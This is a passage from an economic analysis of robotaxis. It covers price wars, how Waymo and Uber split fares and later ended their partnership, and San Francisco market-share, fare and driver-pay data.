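| Individuals, cheap | Lower | Better off | Better off |
| Individuals, expensive | Higher | Worse off | Better off |

A platform that has bought cars cuts its fares to fill them, and its rival follows. Suppose two platforms each make 1,000 trips at a profit of $2 a trip. Driverless cars save them $2 a trip, but the price war lowers fares by $3 and raises each platform's trips to 1,200. Profit per trip falls to $1, and each platform earns $1,200 instead of $2,000. If the cars saved $5 a trip, with the same fares and number of trips, each platform would earn $4,800.

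The effect of cost is reversed when the cars are privately owned. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains that when two platforms can cheaply call in other people's cars, either can start a price war at any time. Expensive cars make price wars harder to start, which protects profits.

The two papers study different kinds of competition, since the platform in Noh and colleagues' model has only human drivers. But both find that expensive driverless cars can leave society worse off if a company has to buy them before it knows how much they will earn. Siddiq and Taylor's result also weakens the case for high robotaxi valuations, because even a large saving on drivers can go to riders through lower fares.

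### How large the saving would have to be

Falling vehicle costs could overturn the platform's advantage. According to WTOP's *Should Uber and Lyft drivers worry about robotaxis taking their rides?* (2026), the advantage holds unless robotaxi companies can charge about half of what ride-hailing companies do. Tunca thought that unlikely within five to ten years. A company can't charge half for long unless its costs fall that far too. If it charged $10 for a trip that costs $20 by ride-hailing, the car in the earlier example, with fixed costs of $120 a day, would need 30 trips a day to break even. At 18 trips, its fixed costs would have to fall to $72 a day to break even.

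BCG and McKinsey both expect driverless rides to cost about $1.30 a mile in 2035, roughly half of the $2 to $3 that a human-driven ride costs now. Their forecasts reach Tunca's threshold near the end of the ten years. If Asplund's $1.40 is right, Waymo's direct costs are already close to that threshold, but the company still has to spread its central costs over many more rides. That could take much less than ten years if the fleet grows as planned, so Tunca's timing looks somewhat cautious.

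Cheaper cars would also make human drivers less competitive at rush hour. In the example with 400 cars, the last 200 become cheaper than a $15 driver once each car's fixed costs fall below $54 a day. The blog's figures for insurance and wear come to about $53 a day for a Tesla Model Y and would come to about $56 for a Waymo van bought for $50,000. Including depots would raise both figures, but the newest cars are nearly cheap enough for a company to own as many as it needs at the peak.

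Uber doesn't seem to be relying on its drivers alone. Smart Cities Dive reports that it plans to acquire at least 20,000 cars from Lucid and up to 50,000 from Rivian, and to invest more than $10 billion in robotaxis. To the extent that Uber owns those cars, it will take on the risk that causes problems for its rivals in Noh and colleagues' model.

Even cheap robotaxis wouldn't reach every market at once. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect that they will eventually replace 55 to 85% of taxi and ride-hailing trips in economically developed cities, but will remain concentrated in large, high-wage cities for at least a decade. Molla reported Uber's chief executive as saying that the company's 20 largest American cities supply only 30% of its American bookings and 25% of its American profits. Drivers could therefore lose most of the work in those cities while Uber kept much of its business elsewhere.

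### Private cars as extra supply

Tesla could also meet peak demand with its customers' cars. Elon Musk has proposed that owners lend their cars to Tesla's ride service when they aren't using them, in return for part of the fares. Tesla would then not have to buy cars that stand idle for 20 hours a day. If it rented a car for the four rush hours at $6 an hour, the rent would add $4 to each of the car's six trips. With the $6 running cost, a trip would cost $10 instead of $26, which is also less than the $15 with a driver.

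The difficulty is timing. Molla pointed out that people mostly drive their own cars at busy times, which is when the service would need them. Wang, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*, built a model of this problem. A platform with some driverless cars of its own can also rent private ones, at a price it sets for each hour and district. It tries to minimise the total of rent, running costs and fares lost when it can't serve a passenger. Owners lend their cars only if they are free and the rent exceeds the lowest payment they would accept. If M owners are free and their lowest acceptable payments are spread evenly between a and b, then a rent of P brings in

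M × (P − a) / (b − a)

cars. Suppose 1,000 owners are free and would accept between $2 and $10 an hour. A rent of $6 brings in 500 cars for $3,000 an hour. If half of those owners need their cars at rush hour, the platform has to pay $10 to get the same 500, or $5,000. Getting more cars also means paying more for those it already has. With all 1,000 owners free, raising the rent from $6 to $8 adds 250 cars and $3,000 to the bill, so each extra car costs $12 an hour.

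A car also has to return to its owner's district on time. A half-hour trip to another district uses up at least an hour of the time when the owner doesn't need the car, and more if the owner wants a margin for delays. Wang and colleagues find that renting out private cars works best when owners and passengers travel at different times, owners need little margin for delays, and the cars don't have to drive far between jobs. In their simulation of Chicago, many empty cars went to busy areas, but some outlying districts still had good service because fewer passengers there competed for cars.

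The model takes demand and fares as given, so it leaves out the price war that Siddiq and Taylor expect when private driverless cars are cheap. It also assumes that private cars can drive themselves without supervision, which Tesla's can't yet do. If Tesla succeeds, anyone with a suitable car could add to the supply of rides, which would help riders but make it harder for Waymo, or Tesla itself, to keep fares well above costs.

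## Whether the car operator or the booking app keeps the profit

The last of the four premises is that the company running the cars keeps most of the profit. When one company supplies the car and another company's app supplies the passenger, they have to split what the ride earns. Each side's share depends mostly on how well it could do without the other.

### How two companies might divide $5

Suppose a robotaxi ride yields $5 of profit for the app and the car's operator together. Without this operator, the app would earn a dollars from the same passenger, perhaps by sending a human driver. Without the app, the operator would earn o dollars from the same car in the same time. Neither will accept less than that. In a model of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets what it could earn alone plus half of whatever remains:

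app's profit = (5 + a − o) / 2

operator's profit = (5 + o − a) / 2

A company that finds a way to earn another dollar on its own therefore gets 50 cents more from the deal, and its partner gets 50 cents less.

| Situation | App alone (a) | Operator alone (o) | App's share | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an alternative | $0 | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Several operators offer equally good cars | $4.50 | $0 | $4.75 | $0.25 |
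| Only one operator has good cars, and it has its own app | $0.50 | $4.00 | $0.75 | $4.25 |
| The same operator, with a car that would otherwise stand parked | $0.50 | $0 | $2.75 | $2.25 |

In the second row, a rival operator would carry the passenger for 50 cents, so this operator has to accept less. In the third and fourth rows, the app's only alternative is a human driver, which is worth about 50 cents to the app. That is close to the 47 cents of operating profit Uber makes on an average $20 trip.

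If a and o add up to more than $5, no division of the $5 satisfies both companies, and they earn more apart. An operator that could earn $4.75 through its own app would have no reason to share rides with an app that can earn 50 cents by sending a human driver, because the app's share would leave the operator at most $4.50. Partners can therefore separate even if neither has bargained badly.

### Waymo and Uber from 2023 to 2028

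Waymo and Uber fought in court over self-driving trade secrets before they became partners. In May 2023, Waymo (2023) announced a multi-year agreement to offer a set number of its cars on Uber's app in Phoenix, for rides and deliveries. Waymo kept selling rides there through its own app.

Under a second, much broader agreement in September 2024, Uber's app became the only place to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. Uber would dispatch, clean and repair the cars, while Waymo would run the driving system, roadside help and rider support, according to Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* (2024). Uber and Waymo said in their joint announcement that people who requested an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride might be matched with a Waymo.

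The Austin service opened in March 2025 and Atlanta's followed in June. Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Austin had 300 cars and its service area had grown from 40 to 130 square miles. But Waymo announced no cities with Uber after Atlanta. By July 2026 it had opened in six more cities through its own app, not counting San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

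Waymo took its Phoenix cars off Uber's app in May 2026, though the companies confirmed it only in late June, after riders had noticed. Popa reported that the cars rejoined Waymo's own fleet, which also carries DoorDash orders and public transit passengers for the company Via.

News came out in July that Waymo had notified Uber that it plans to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, the earliest date their contract allows. The existing cars will stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028, when the contract ends, so riders should be able to book them on either app for about four months. TTNews reported that Uber will then also be free to offer other companies' robotaxis in both cities. The exclusive arrangement has therefore limited both companies' alternatives.

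Waymo objected to how Uber cleaned and routed the cars, and Uber objected that Waymo suddenly withdrew them in bad weather, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters. Uber also argued that the partnership had "unsustainable financial terms". IT之家, citing the same report, added that people familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing when a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta in May. Uber had written to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute, so it is hard to know who was more at fault.

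Some friction was likely even if both companies behaved well, because one paid for work that partly benefited the other. Suppose an extra cleaning costs Uber $10 and brings in $16 of later profit from satisfied riders, which the companies share equally. Uber would lose $2 and so wouldn't clean the car, although a company that did both jobs would gain $6 by cleaning it.

### Who needed the other more

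Waymo needs Uber less than it used to. Slashdot reported in November 2026 that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company had partnered in the early days "because we didn't have the scale" and now wanted its own relationship with riders. A rider who uses Waymo's app is worth more to the company than the profit on one ride, because having more direct customers raises o in every later negotiation. So leaving Uber can make sense for Waymo even if its Austin cars earn a little less at first.

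Uber contributed mainly by keeping the cars busy. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Dara Khosrowshahi said that each robotaxi on its app often makes somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s in trips a day, compared with about 18 across Waymo's whole fleet. In the earlier example, a robotaxi costs $120 a day plus $6 a trip. With 18 trips at $20 each, it makes a profit of $132 a day on its operator's own app. With 27 trips, it makes the same profit if the booking app keeps 23% of each fare. If the app adds only 30% more trips, as Uber reported for Austin and Atlanta, the operator matches that profit when the app keeps 16%.

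Uber's revenue is about 25% of what its customers pay, and giving up that share would be too much for the operator in either case. The real limit could be higher than in the example, which leaves out what an operator spends on advertising, payments and customer support for its own app. Uber also did work on the cars in Austin, which could raise the limit further. The companies haven't published how they divide fares. But if Uber needed more than Waymo would gain from the extra trips, that would explain why Uber disliked the terms and Waymo still wanted to leave.

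Neither company would lose much at present. At 25 trips a day, the 300 cars in Austin would give about 52,500 rides a week, which is roughly a tenth of Waymo's total but only about one in 5,700 of Uber's 300 million weekly trips. But Uber has few other driverless cars. It expects about 700 on its app by the end of 2026, and Waymo's Austin fleet would be more than two-fifths of them. Uber would be in a weak position if riders came to prefer robotaxis and only Waymo could supply them.

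### Uber pays for more suppliers

Khosrowshahi told investors in August 2026 that Uber did not want to depend on one partner. He planned to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars over the coming years (Yildirim, 2026, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*). Uber had them in seven cities and expected to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year, though that count includes services with an operator in the car.

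Part of the money buys stakes in companies that develop driving software. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on the call that Uber often ties these investments to technical milestones and gets an early claim on the cars. The partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for each dollar from Uber. According to S&P Global (2026), Uber has invested in Nuro, an American developer, and put $300 million into the carmaker Lucid, whose large electric cars for Uber will use Nuro's system. *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Waabi, a Canadian developer that had worked mainly on trucks, agreed to put 25,000 robotaxis on Uber's app.

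Uber is also equipping hundreds of cars with robotaxi sensors and plans to share the recordings with its partners, so that each developer has less driving data to collect itself. This spending is meant to create more good operators, which would move Uber from the third row to the second in the bargaining example. Uber would benefit from having several competing suppliers even if it owned none of them.

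The rest of the money supports depots, fleet operations and orders from carmakers. Krishnamurthy said Uber had committed to about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years. Lucid's 20,000, Waabi's 25,000 and up to 50,000 from Rivian would account for up to 95,000 of them, if Uber counts all three. Khosrowshahi expected the Lucid to cost $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 120,000 cars would cost $9 billion, leaving little of the money for anything else. That is presumably why Uber wants outside investors to finance some of the cars.

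According to Nachez's *Robotaxi in London*, Uber has chosen to own and run the fleet in London, while Wayve supplies the software. The cars were to start with a safety operator on board. Uber keeps whatever remains after Wayve's fee, but it also pays when the cars stand idle. It has therefore given up part of a platform's advantage to avoid relying on an operator like Waymo.

So far the plans are much larger than the fleet. Uber expects more than 2,000 driverless cars on its app in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That is less than 2% of the 120,000 commitments and a tenth of Waymo's target for the end of that year. If the $10 billion raised Uber's profit by $2 on each robotaxi ride, a 10% yearly return would take 500 million rides a year, or about 55,000 cars making 25 trips a day, before allowing for wear on any cars Uber buys. With 2,000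 cars, the gain would be about $37 million a year.

Suppliers could also fail to deliver. On the August call, Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether Lucid could meet its commitments after recent bad news. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was cutting costs and that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has invested in both Lucid and Uber, still supported the carmaker. A guaranteed order helps a struggling carmaker, but Uber would have fewer cars to offer if Lucid could not deliver them.

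### Lyft shares a city and Tesla shares nothing

Waymo's agreement with Lyft in Nashville gives Waymo more freedom than its Austin agreement. Under the plan the companies announced in 2025, Waymo would first sell rides through its own app and later also send some cars to Lyft's riders. Flexdrive, a Lyft subsidiary, would maintain and charge the fleet, so Lyft can earn something from the cars even when riders book through Waymo. But Lyft has little power to demand a large share of the fare. Lyft also agreed in November 2024 to offer cars from May Mobility, an American developer, in Atlanta, and in August 2025 to bring Baidu's cars to Germany and Britain.

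Tesla offers its robotaxis only through its own app. Khosrowshahi said in 2025 that he had discussed a partnership with Elon Musk, but that Tesla wanted to build its service alone. Tesla can advertise to the millions of people who already own its cars, so it may expect to find riders cheaply. Musk also plans to carry passengers in customers' cars, which gives Tesla another reason to avoid an outside app, because it would have to split each fare with both the car's owner and the app.

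Offering rides only through its own app puts Tesla at a disadvantage while its fleet is small. An Uber passenger who can't get a robotaxi can still get a human driver, but a Tesla passenger has to wait or open another app, and Tesla's service was still known for long waits a year after its launch. If Tesla put its cars on Uber in a city where it was free to use only its own app, that would be good evidence that even a famous operator needs riders from another company's app.

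### Why the app could win

Uber's managers think that many companies will learn to build driverless cars but few will have enough riders to keep them busy. At a conference in 2025, Uber's finance chief expressed "very, very high conviction" that the platform was the right model, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. An operator without its own riders would accept a fairly low share of the fare to keep its cars busy. Riders would benefit from an app that could send a human driver when all the robotaxis were taken.

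In *Booking.com of robotaxi*, Asplund counts more than 25 self-driving partnerships at Uber. Travel booking sites are a useful comparison. They can charge hotels substantial commissions because most hotels are small and have many competitors nearby. Airlines are fewer and better known, and the large American ones stopped paying travel agents a standard commission in 2002. Uber therefore needs many small, competing robotaxi operators if it is to charge them substantial commissions.

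Khosrowshahi said on the call that people had once expected a single AI model to dominate, but several leading ones emerged, and he expects the same of driverless cars. This comparison supports the forecast of many suppliers better than the forecast of a powerful app, since the leading AI developers also sell directly to the public. He also pointed out that Google entered AI search late and did well because of its brand and distribution. But Google had its own AI models, while Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020.

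Uber probably needs at least two suppliers as good as Waymo, because a single one could bargain almost as hard as Waymo does. If each of five suppliers has an independent 30% chance of matching Waymo's present standard by 2030, as in the earlier example, there is a 47% chance that at least two succeed. The case for the app would look wrong if good suppliers arrived but moved their riders to their own apps once their fleets had grown, or if Uber kept a much smaller profit on robotaxi rides than on rides with drivers.

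### Why the operator could win

Waymo's managers act as though riders will choose the car first and the app second. A rider who wants a driverless car gains little from an app that may send a human driver instead, as Mawakana complained. Waymo's record supports this view, because it sells most of its rides through its own app and no longer needs Uber to introduce it to the public. It also knows when a car will need charging or repairs and can plan its fleet without negotiating with a partner.

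Asymmetric Investing's *Waymo & Uber Break-Up*, by an investor who owns shares in both parent companies, describes the split as Waymo choosing the integrated model. The author welcomed the split because both companies now have a clearer plan, but noted that it puts pressure on the suppliers Uber relies on. If none of them becomes good enough, Uber will be left earning 75 cents of the $5, as shown in the third row of the table.

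This case depends on Waymo filling its cars without Uber's help. Austin will be a good test in 2028, because Waymo will have years of trips on Uber's app there for comparison. If daily trips per car fell sharply once riders could book directly with Waymo, or if Waymo had to cut fares to keep the cars busy, Waymo would need the app more than its managers believe. A rival with equally good cars on Uber's app would also weaken Waymo, even if Waymo never worked with Uber again.

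### Using apps to fill spare cars

Both models could also operate in the same city. An operator could keep its cars for its own riders at rush hour, when it can earn $4 or more per ride on its own, and offer them to Uber or Lyft at night, when they would otherwise be parked. Uber also has fewer riders at night, but still far more than a few hundred robotaxis could carry. On those rides, the app would get $2.75 and the operator $2.25 (fourth row of the table), and both would gain. The Nashville agreement is close to this arrangement, and Truslow and Higgins also prefer mixed networks.

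The operator's risk is that some of these passengers would have used its own app anyway. If Waymo gets $2.25 for a ride booked through Uber and $4 for one booked directly, it is worse off under the arrangement if more than 56% of its Uber passengers would otherwise have booked directly. That share is likely to be low in a new city and to rise as people get to know Waymo.

Phoenix was the only city where riders could book a Waymo through both Waymo's own app and Uber's, and Waymo ended the arrangement after less than three years. This is evidence against the two apps coexisting for long. But Waymo kept working with DoorDash and Via there. A DoorDash order can fill an idle car without getting passengers used to booking through a rival's app, so Waymo may be willing to let other companies use its cars if it doesn't have to share its riders with them.

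Operators and booking apps therefore seem most likely to coexist in smaller cities and in places where an operator has just arrived, with more riders booking directly as the operator's fleet grows. These partnerships would look more likely to last if Waymo kept its cars on Lyft in Nashville after its own app became popular there, or renewed with Uber in Austin after May 2028. If Waymo left both, the apps would probably have to rely on operators too small to attract enough riders themselves.

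## What has happened where robotaxis already compete

San Francisco has the most complete record of a robotaxi company taking business from Uber and Lyft. In August 2023, Waymo had almost none of the city's ride-hailing sales. By April 2025, it had more than a quarter of sales inside its service area, although it usually charged more than either rival.

### Waymo's share of San Francisco

The best-known figures come from YipitData, a research firm that estimates companies' sales from the receipts they email to customers. Its sample covers more than a million American email accounts, according to BOND, an investment firm that published the series. YipitData adds up gross bookings for paid rides in the area where Waymo operates. *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (Donnelly, 2025) reports that a ride has to start and end inside that area to count, so the early figures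 leave out airport trips. Waymo drew level with Lyft at 22% of these bookings in November 2024, CleanTechnica (2025) reported, and had 27% by the following spring, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US*.

Card payments give a lower figure. Waymo received just over 14% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending in the first two weeks of January 2025, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025).

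| Date | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | About 0% | 66% | 34% | Email receipts, Waymo's area |
| End of 2023 | About 2% | 63% | 35% | Card payments, San Francisco as a whole |
| Late 2024 | 22% | 55% | 22% | Email receipts, Waymo's area |
| Early January 2025 | Over 14% | Under 55% | 31% | Card payments, San Francisco as a whole |
| April 2025 | 27% | Over 50% | Less than Waymo | Email receipts, Waymo's area |
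| June 2026 | 15% | – | – | Email receipts, Waymo's much larger area |

Much of the gap between 22% and 14% is probably due to the samples covering different areas. With 22% of sales inside its zone and none outside, Waymo would have 14% of the whole market if the zone accounted for 64% of the spending, which is plausible. Lyft's figures fit this explanation less well. To have 22% inside the zone and 31% overall, Lyft would need about 47% of the spending outside, far more than the 34% or 35% it had before Waymo grew. So the two samples probably also contain somewhat different customers.

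The 15% for June 2026 probably reflects a larger measured area rather than a collapse in Waymo's business. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, a Russian report that cites Business Insider, explains that the area YipitData measures grew with Waymo's service. Suppose the old and new districts have equal sales, and Waymo takes 27% in the old ones and 3% in the new. Its share of the combined area is then 15%, even though it has lost no customers. Waymo's rides in California also rose by half in the year to September 2026. Asplund put Waymo's San Francisco share at about 25% in 2026 and Uber's at 55%, close to the figures for the smaller area.

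Waymo has won a lot of business for a newcomer but is far from having most of the market. Its gains suggest that the first company in a city doesn't necessarily keep its riders. Uber, the first in ride-hailing, had two-thirds of the sales in Waymo's area and lost 11 percentage points in about sixteen months. Donnelly took this as a sign that riders have little loyalty to any platform as long as waits are reasonable. If that is right, a company with equally good cars could take riders from Waymo too.

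### Rides taken and rides added

A company can lose market share without losing sales if the market grows. When Uber's share fell from 66% to 55%, its bookings would have stayed level if total sales in the area had grown by 20%. Lyft would have needed 55% growth to keep its bookings level, so it very likely lost rides.

Card data from Earnest Analytics suggest that Waymo takes money directly from Uber, but they don't establish it. Uber customers who tried Waymo spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first paid Waymo ride, 7.2% more than a year earlier. Four quarters after that ride, the average was $174. Earnest did not compare these customers with Uber customers who never tried Waymo. People may also be most likely to try a new service when they are travelling unusually often, in which case their spending would have fallen anyway.

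YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) includes that comparison. The firm followed established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. Of these, 268 first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025, and 9,493 never used it. YipitData compared each group's rides in the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The table gives average rides per person, and some of the Uber figures are calculated from YipitData's percentages.

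| Group | Rides counted | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters | Uber, Lyft and Waymo | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% |
| Waymo adopters | Uber only | 18.6 | 16.0 | −13.8% |
| Other Uber riders | Uber and Lyft | 12.9 | 11.4 | −11.6% |
| Other Uber riders | Uber only | 10.8 | 9.4 | −13.2% |

Uber trips fell at almost the same rate in both groups. Any fixed group of customers tends to use a service less as some of them move away or buy a car. New customers replace them, so the decline doesn't mean Uber is shrinking in these cities.

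The adopters took 25.3 rides each, about five more than the 20.1 they would have taken if their total had fallen as much as everyone else's. Their combined rides on Waymo and Lyft also rose by about five. This means that nearly all their Waymo rides added to their ride-hailing if they used Lyft as much as before, and a little over half did if they gave up Lyft altogether. Some of the extra rides presumably replaced bus trips or drives in the rider's own car.

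However, the group of adopters has only 268 people. If a typical rider's Uber use changes by 15 rides from one year to the next, the group's average has a margin of error of about 1.8 rides. Their Uber trips could then have fallen by anywhere from 4% to 23%, and Waymo could have taken a tenth of their Uber trips without it showing up in the comparison.

The riders also chose for themselves whether to adopt Waymo. Someone who sells a car or starts a job across town will need more rides and may install Waymo's app for that reason. Waymo would then appear to cause extra travel that would have happened anyway. The adopters were heavy users, who took 72% more Uber trips than the other group at the start. Someone who takes two rides a month may instead replace one of them with a Waymo ride. YipitData calls the results associations and warns that they may not apply to later, more typical riders.

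Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, argues that robotaxis enlarge the market. He said he saw no effect from Waymo's launches on Uber's overall business, and that Uber's share in San Francisco and Los Angeles was higher than six months before, according to Stocktwits' *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*. The panel also suggests that the market grew, but the extra rides went to Waymo, and Uber earns nothing from rides booked on Waymo's app. A larger market helps Uber only where robotaxis bring riders to its own app, as in Austin and Atlanta. If Uber measures its share inside Waymo's service area, that share may have risen simply because Waymo expanded into suburbs where it still has few riders.

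### What riders pay and how long they wait

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected fares in the Bay Area from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026. The medians below come from Obi's release (2026), and the averages from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

| Service | Median fare | Average fare | Waymo's median compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $17.25 | $19.69 | – |
| Uber | $14.94 | $17.47 | 15% higher |
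| Lyft | $12.99 | $15.47 | 33% higher |
| Tesla | $7.39 | $8.17 | 133% higher |

Tesla's cars there still had a person in the driver's seat, so a $7.39 fare shows how little Tesla will charge to attract riders but is poor evidence of what a driverless ride costs. Tesla's customers also waited longest, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). For a rider who values time at $30 an hour, saving $7.55 over Uber would make up for about 15 extra minutes of waiting.

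The Star reported that Waymo's market share was growing quickly in mid-2025, even though its fares were typically higher than Uber's and its waits longer. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, attributed its success to safety, well-kept cars and the absence of a driver. More than a third of its users earned less than $100,000 a year, roughly the city's median salary.

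Many riders were evidently willing to pay extra for a Waymo, but it is less clear how much extra, because passengers often tip a human driver. A 15% tip brings the median Uber fare to $17.18, seven cents less than the Waymo fare. For riders who always tip, the premium over Uber had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, and they were choosing mainly based on the quality of the ride and the length of the wait.

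The premium has also been shrinking. Obi's earlier research found that Waymo charged 30 to 40% more than Uber and Lyft. Its latest study found that Waymo charged 12 to 27% more on average, partly because Uber and Lyft had raised their prices. A company with few cars can fill them with the riders who most want a driverless ride. As it adds cars, it has to attract riders who care less about having no driver, and some of them will pay no premium.

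California's figures for the summer of 2026 may be an early sign of this. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. The average ride lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, but the fleet's total miles grew much faster than its miles with passengers. Weak demand is one possible cause, but Waymo may also have been moving cars into new districts, and it did not use freeways for part of the quarter. If weak demand is the main cause, lower fares are the obvious remedy.

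No American city has yet had a large driverless fleet that charges much less than human drivers do. Waymo has gained its market share at higher prices, which suggests that it doesn't need to be cheaper to build a good business. Taking most of the market is harder, because the remaining riders have so far preferred a cheaper or quicker Uber.

### Drivers and the platforms' share of the fare

Gridwise, which collects trip and earnings data from drivers, found that drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Quartz. The national decline was 2.6%, and in Los Angeles it was almost 10%, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026). The extra decline in the five cities is modest. If pay per trip stayed the same, it would reduce a driver's earnings by about 67 cents an hour, based on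 the national average of $24.41 an hour that Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* gives for the second quarter of 2026.

Hourly pay fell over 2025 in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco while it rose about 2% nationally. It did not fall in Austin or Atlanta, where Waymo's cars share Uber's app with human drivers. That matches Lian and van Ryzin's model, in which drivers lose most when robotaxis arrive on a separate app. But in earlier Gridwise data reported by The Rideshare Guy, Austin was one of four cities where hourly pay fell by 3.8 to 6.9%, and some veteran drivers there described losses of 30 to 40%. In Atlanta, a drivers' union campaigning for limits on robotaxis told lawmakers of lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Veterans and union members may have more to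 complain about than other drivers, but they may also be the ones who depend on the work.

Over a longer period, however, San Francisco drivers' earnings rose. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that they earned 16% more per quarter in the spring of 2026 than two years before. Khosrowshahi has also claimed that driver earnings are higher where robotaxis operate. The quarterly increase doesn't contradict the fall in hourly pay during 2025, because average quarterly earnings can rise when drivers work longer hours or when low earners stop driving. In Los Angeles, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026).

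Platforms seem to have absorbed much of the competitive pressure in San Francisco by taking lower fees. The median fare on a human-driven trip there stayed at $16.95 from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, while the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Nationally, the median fee rose to $3.54. At the lower fee, platforms would need 89% more trips in San Francisco to collect the same total. Uber can therefore keep more than half of a city's bookings and still lose much of its income there.

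Noh and colleagues' model predicts such a cut in commission. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, far more than other incentives fell. But the differences between cities don't fit competition from Waymo very well.

| City | Waymo's public launch | Where riders book | Waymo's share of bookings, June 2026 | Change in platforms' fee rate, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
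| Phoenix | October 2020 | Waymo's app | 16% | −12.9% |
| San Francisco | June 2024 | Waymo's app | 15% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | Waymo's app | 15% | −3.3% |
| Austin | March 2025 | Uber's app | – | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | Uber's app | – | −28.7% |

Waymo had the same share of bookings in Los Angeles and San Francisco, yet the fee rate hardly changed in Los Angeles and nearly halved in San Francisco. Atlanta had the second-largest fall, even though riders there can book a Waymo only through Uber. Insurance costs, local rules on driver pay and competition between Uber and Lyft could all have changed the fees, and Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from the effects of such factors. The San Francisco figures are still a serious concern for Uber's shareholders, but they come from one city.

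### Whether arriving first has mattered

Waymo's early start in Phoenix does not seem to have given it a lead that kept growing, though Phoenix is where such an effect should be clearest. Waymo opened to the public there four years before it did in Los Angeles, according to Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*. It now has 16% of bookings in Phoenix and 15% in Los Angeles, down from recent peaks of 19% and 17%. Asplund estimates that it provides about 100,000 rides a week in Phoenix and 90,000 in Los Angeles.

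The comparison is imperfect because Waymo spent its first years in Phoenix with a small fleet and improving software, and because the two service areas differ. Uber's app carried only a little over a dozen Waymo cars there, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026). Still, Waymo had the city's driverless market almost to itself for years, and most riders kept using human drivers. It could match its Phoenix share in Los Angeles within twenty months, which suggests that the number and quality of the cars matter more than when they arrive.

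Robotaxi companies also have many potential customers left to attract in Los Angeles. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, a policy research group, 5% of county residents had used a driverless ride service in the past year and about 28% had used one with a driver. Users of driverless services tended to be younger and better educated.

San Francisco doesn't yet have competing paid driverless services. As of August 2026, Waymo sold every paid driverless ride in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Tesla operates there under the kind of permit that limousine companies use, and Zoox's rides are free. Zoox's monthly users roughly doubled between January and June 2026, and its share of the users of three robotaxi apps rose from 15% to a quarter, by Apptopia's count. Zoox had also quadrupled its San Francisco service area in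 March. People don't mind installing a second robotaxi app when the rides are free, but they may be less interested when Zoox starts to charge.

Atlanta is no test at all for now, because Waymo and Uber aren't competing for the same riders there.

Several Chinese cities have more than one driverless operator, and Baidu's earlier start did not shut out Pony.ai. Pony.ai says its newest cars cover their own costs in Guangzhou, where WeRide also runs robotaxis, so a later company can evidently find enough riders in a city it shares with a rival. Cheap cars make this easier. Asplund puts the price of Baidu's robotaxi at $28,000 to $30,000, while tariffs and other restrictions keep such cars away from American operators. The number of rivals also partly reflects policy, because city governments decide who gets a permit and for how many cars. Each company's fleet is still small compared with the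 number of human drivers, which leaves room for several companies. Sharing a city will be harder once the fleets are large enough to compete mainly with one another.

Austin is the best American test of whether a head start lasts. Waymo began giving driverless rides there ten months before Tesla, but Tesla's driverless mileage jumped 30% in one week in October 2026 and slightly exceeded Waymo's spring average. Waymo's head start did not stop Tesla from reaching a similar size, at least in miles. However, Waymo's riders had to book through Uber, which may have held it back. Miles also include empty driving, so Tesla could have matched Waymo's mileage with far fewer passengers. Elsewhere Waymo remains well ahead. Its Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles fleets each drive more miles than Tesla's entire driverless network, as Lambert noted. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each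 quarter ends, so its Austin average for the quarter that includes that October week should come out in early 2027.
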